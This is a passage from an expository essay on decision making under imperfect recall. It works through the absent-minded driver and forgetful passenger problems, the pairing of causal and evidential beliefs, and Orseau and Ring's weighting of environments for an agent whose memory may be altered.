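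A comment on the essay explains the 0.53 in the table as the value of p a driver would choose if they maximised the expected payoff averaged over all the exits they reach, which is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This average counts twice any trip that reaches both exits, although the driver receives only one payoff for it.

Counting a trip twice is right when the payoff also comes twice. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, describe a passenger in a car that leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two identical exits. Someone offers a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start the chance of this is 1/4, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit the passenger gives it a probability of 1/3 and expects to gain $3.33. Buying at every exit is indeed profitable:

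1/2 × (−30) + 1/4 × (−60) + 1/4 × (200 − 60) = $5 per trip

The passenger buys a second ticket only when the car has passed the first exit, which is when a ticket is worth buying.

### Matching the belief to the decision rule

Later work attributes much of the disagreement to a mismatch between beliefs and decision rules. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of forming a belief at the exit. The driver can count visits to exits, which gives the first exit a probability of 1/(1 + p), or 3/5 for the best plan. Alternatively, the driver can count each trip once and divide it equally between the exits it reaches, which gives (1 − p) + p/2, or 2/3.

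Counting visits fits causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, so the driver changes the action at this exit and holds the other fixed. Counting trips fits evidential decision theory, which also treats an action as evidence about other choices, so the driver assumes that any change applies at both exits. Since each trip counts once and every trip reaches an exit, this second driver's expected payoff at the exit is 4p − 3p², the same as at the bar. Both pairings support the original plan. The driver who moved to p = 4/9 counted visits but assumed that the change would apply at both exits.

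The opposite mismatch also costs money. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a fair coin toss determines whether someone will face the same choice once or twice. Each time, a bookmaker offers a bet that wins $1.10 if the choice comes up once and loses $1 if it comes up twice. Someone who counts trips and judges each bet separately gives both results a probability of 1/2 and accepts. But they lose $2 if the choice comes up twice, so their average loss is 45 cents per toss. An evidential reasoner who counts trips would refuse because they would take both losses into account.

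In Shangri-La, the traveller reaches the doubtful memory state only once, whichever road they take, so both ways of counting give the same belief and the two decision theories agree.

A plan can pass either test without being the best one. In a simplified version of an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent can go left, go right or stop. It earns 5 if it goes left and then, in the same memory state, goes right, and 0 otherwise. Always stopping earns 0 but passes the causal test, because changing a single action never produces the full sequence and so gains nothing. The evidential test selects the better plan of going left or right with equal probability, which earns 5/4 on average. In more complicated problems, an inferior plan can pass the evidential test too.

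Finding the best plan may take a great deal of computation. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the driver's problem with three identical decisions and an expected payoff of 10p² − 9p³. This payoff is still easy to maximise, and its maximum is about 1.83 at p = 20/27. But any polynomial of this general type can arise from some problem with imperfect recall, and maximising such polynomials is NP-hard. In the paper's tests, a commercial program that searches for the true optimum finished only on tiny problems. Methods that looked only for a plan that passes the causal test could handle much larger ones.

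*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the one-exit test to games with several players and proves that a set of strategies that passes it always exists. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) still discusses whether the concept of absentmindedness is compatible with classical decision theory, although it finds no contradiction in the driver's story itself.

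### The regress of past and future selves

The driver knows the road, the payoffs and the number of exits. Orseau and Ring consider an agent that knows much less. It knows its own code and its present memory state m, and it knows that the environment can change its memory. It does not know which environment it is in, what it did before, or how many steps have passed.

AIXI treats its record as certain, so it only has to consider possible futures. The new agent also has to consider possible pasts, and the pasts and futures depend on each other. Suppose the robot's entire memory is "lamp: lit", and it has to choose a corridor.

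1. To work out the value of going left, the robot has to predict its next memory state and what it will do then.
2. At that point it will again be ignorant of its past. What it does will depend on which environments and earlier actions could have produced the new memory.
3. To find this out, it has to simulate itself in every memory state it might previously have been in. One of these is "lamp: lit", where it is still trying to decide what to do.

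The driver faces a small version of this problem. The best p depends on α, the probability of being at the first exit, and α depends on p. The driver can solve for both at once because there are only two exits, but the robot has infinitely many possible memory states, so its simulations never reach a starting point.

Planning in advance avoids the regress, at least in principle. Orseau and Ring define the value of a policy π before the first step as

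V(π) = Σ over ν of ρ(ν) × V(π, ν)

Here ρ(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected total discounted utility of following π in ν from the beginning. The best policy is the one with the highest V(π). Because of Theorem 3, the agent has to consider random policies as well as deterministic ones.

Orseau and Ring call this definition "not very informative" because it does not give the probability of the present memory state. But the absent-minded driver can find the best plan without knowing the probability of being at either exit. The robot could likewise compare whole policies from the first step, pick the best, and take the action it assigns to "lamp: lit". In this model the environment cannot alter the agent's code, so the agent can repeat the calculation at every step and get the same answer. The calculation is incomputable, as AIXI's is, and the NP-hardness result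 suggests that finite versions will often be difficult too.

### Weighing environments by how often they produce a memory

Orseau and Ring instead look for a way to judge which environments the agent is probably in, given its present memory state. They start with a passive agent, which only observes. For deterministic environments, their equation 4 gives the probability of finding memory state m at an unknown time as

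ρ\*(m) = Σ over q of w(q) × (1/Γ) × [ sum of γ(t) over all steps t at which q produces m ]

The weight w(q) is the prior probability of environment q, and is larger for shorter programs. The discount γ(t) is the weight given to step t, and Γ is the sum of all the discounts, so γ(t)/Γ acts as the probability that the current step is t. An environment therefore gets more credit for producing m often or early.

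For example, let γ(t) = 1/2^t, which sums to 1 over t = 1, 2, 3, …. An environment that always produces "lamp: lit" gets a factor of 1. One that produces it at every odd step gets 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, or 2/3, and one that produces it only at step 10 gets 1/1024. If these are the only three environments and they have equal prior weights, the robot should give them probabilities of about 60%, 40% and 0.06%.

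For an agent that acts, the environment's output also depends on the actions. The agent would like to use the actions it probably took, but working those out would bring back the regress. Orseau and Ring therefore count every possible sequence of actions equally. Their equation 6 is

ρ\*(m) = Σ over q, t and a(1:t) with q(a(1:t)) = m at step t of w(q) × γ(t) / (Γ × |A|^t)

Here a(1:t) is a sequence of t actions, and the sum includes only the sequences after which q produces m at step t. Dividing by |A|^t, the total number of sequences of t actions, gives the fraction that lead to m. The equation treats the agent as if it had chosen every past action uniformly at random. The agent compares environments by how much each contributes to the total.

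### Three environments and two memories

Orseau and Ring illustrate equation 6 with three environments for an agent whose actions are 0 and 1. The copying environment sets the memory to the list of actions so far. The static environment always shows the same string. The ones-printing environment shows a string of t ones after t steps.

Suppose the memory is a string of 20 random bits. The copying environment can produce it only at step 20, and only after one of the 2^20 possible action sequences, so it contributes its weight w times γ(20)/2^20, leaving out the constant Γ. The static environment for this string shows it at every step, whatever the agent does, so it contributes its full weight w, but this weight is small because the environment's program has to contain the string. The ones-printing environment contributes nothing.

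If the memory is a string of 20 ones, the copying environment contributes the same amount as before. The static environment now has a much larger weight because "twenty ones" is a short description. The ones-printing environment produces the string at step 20 after any sequence of actions, so it contributes w × γ(20).

Suppose the copying and printing programs are 10 bits long, and the static program is 10 bits plus a description of the string. That description takes 20 bits for the random string and 9 for the string of ones. The table uses a fast discount, γ(t) = 1/2^t, and a slow one, γ(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), both of which sum to 1. The slow discount gives γ(20) = 1/420.

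| Environment | Random string, fast discount | Random string, slow discount | Twenty ones, fast discount | Twenty ones, slow discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2^−50 | 2^−38.7 | 2^−50 | 2^−38.7 |
| Static | 2^−30 | 2^−30 | 2^−19 | 2^−19 |
| Ones-printing | 0 | 0 | 2^−30 | 2^−18.7 |

For the random string, the static environment wins by about a million to one with the fast discount and 420 to one with the slow discount, although its program is three times as long as the copying program.

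For the string of ones, the result depends on the discount. The static environment is about 2,000 times as probable as the ones-printing environment with the fast discount, but slightly less probable with the slow one. Orseau and Ring mention a similar effect for the discount 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs t. They describe this discount as the closest possible to treating all times equally.

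### What the time discount does to an honest record

The agent cannot give every time step the same weight, because there are infinitely many steps and the weights have to add up to a finite total. Orseau and Ring use the agent's horizon function as the default weighting, but caring little about the distant future is no obvious reason to believe that little time has passed.

This choice has serious consequences for honest records. An honest environment produces a given record of k entries only once, at step k, and only after one particular sequence of k actions. With two possible actions, it contributes w × γ(k)/2^k. A static environment can show the same record all the time. Its program can store k and the list of k actions, and use the honest environment's program to fill in the observations. The static environment's weight is therefore at least about w × 2^(−k) × 2^(−K(k)). Leaving out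 constant factors,

honest contribution / static contribution ≤ γ(k) × 2^K(k)

Suppose the record has 100 entries and describing the number 100 takes 13 bits. With the slow discount, the ratio is at most about 0.8, so the agent cannot become confident that its record is honest. With the fast discount, it is at most 2^(−87), so the agent would be practically certain that its memory was a fixed forgery, and a longer honest record would make it more certain.

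A trusted clock would remove γ(k) from the comparison, because the agent would know the current step. The honest environment could then be up to about 8,000 times as probable as the static one in this example. The clock therefore helps even though the static record has the right length at that moment.

Orseau and Ring also consider counting only the first time each environment produces m, which would make the discount unnecessary. They doubt that this would reflect the real probability of a memory state. For example, an environment that shows m once in a million steps would count as much as one that always shows it. The resulting values would also have an infinite sum over all memory states, because an environment can produce infinitely many different states. The agent could still use the values to compare environments for a given m.

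In the driver's problem, counting only first occurrences means always assuming that this is the first exit. Then α is 1 and the expected payoff is again 4p − 3p², so the driver has no reason to change the plan. Joseph Halpern proposed a rule of this kind, in which the driver reconsiders the plan only at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein could see why a driver who wants to change the plan might infer that this is the first exit, but they asked why a driver who is content with it should rule out being at the second.

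### Ignoring what the agent knows about its own policy

The agent discards the evidence it uses in the recomputation check when it averages over all action sequences. If the 20 random bits in its memory were exactly the actions its deterministic policy would have chosen in the copying environment, that environment would be certain to produce the string at step 20. With the slow discount, its contribution would be 2^(−18.7), about 2,500 times that of the static environment. If a single bit differed from what the policy would have chosen, the copying environment could not have produced the string and its contribution would be zero. Equation 6 gives the copying environment a contribution of 2^(−38.7) in both cases.

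The average can also lead to worse decisions. If the absent-minded driver treats continuing and exiting as equally likely in the past and ignores the discount, the driver assigns a probability of 2/3 instead of 3/5 to being at the first exit. Suppose the driver then decides one exit at a time and plans to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, as in the best plan. Continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the driver departs from the best plan. With this belief, the only stable choice is to continue with probability 5/6, which is worth 1.25, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

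Tewolde and colleagues use an equilibrium approach. They calculate the agent's beliefs from a proposed policy, then check whether the agent would want to change that policy given those beliefs. The agent does not have to simulate an endless series of past and future selves, but several policies may pass the test, and some may be poor.

Orseau and Ring say that equation 6 makes it possible to define an optimal policy with equations similar to AIXI's, but they do not write these out. AIXI takes the action with the highest value. An agent that did the same for each memory state would be deterministic, so it would earn nothing in the environment of Theorem 3. The new equations would have to optimize the probabilities of the actions, taking into account that the same probabilities apply whenever the memory state occurs.

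Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be "no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities". The driver's problem supports this. Counting visits and counting trips give different beliefs at the exit, but each leads to good decisions when paired with a suitable decision rule. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance does not have to choose between these ways of counting. It still needs prior weights for the environments, and two agents that start with different weights may respond differently to the same memory.
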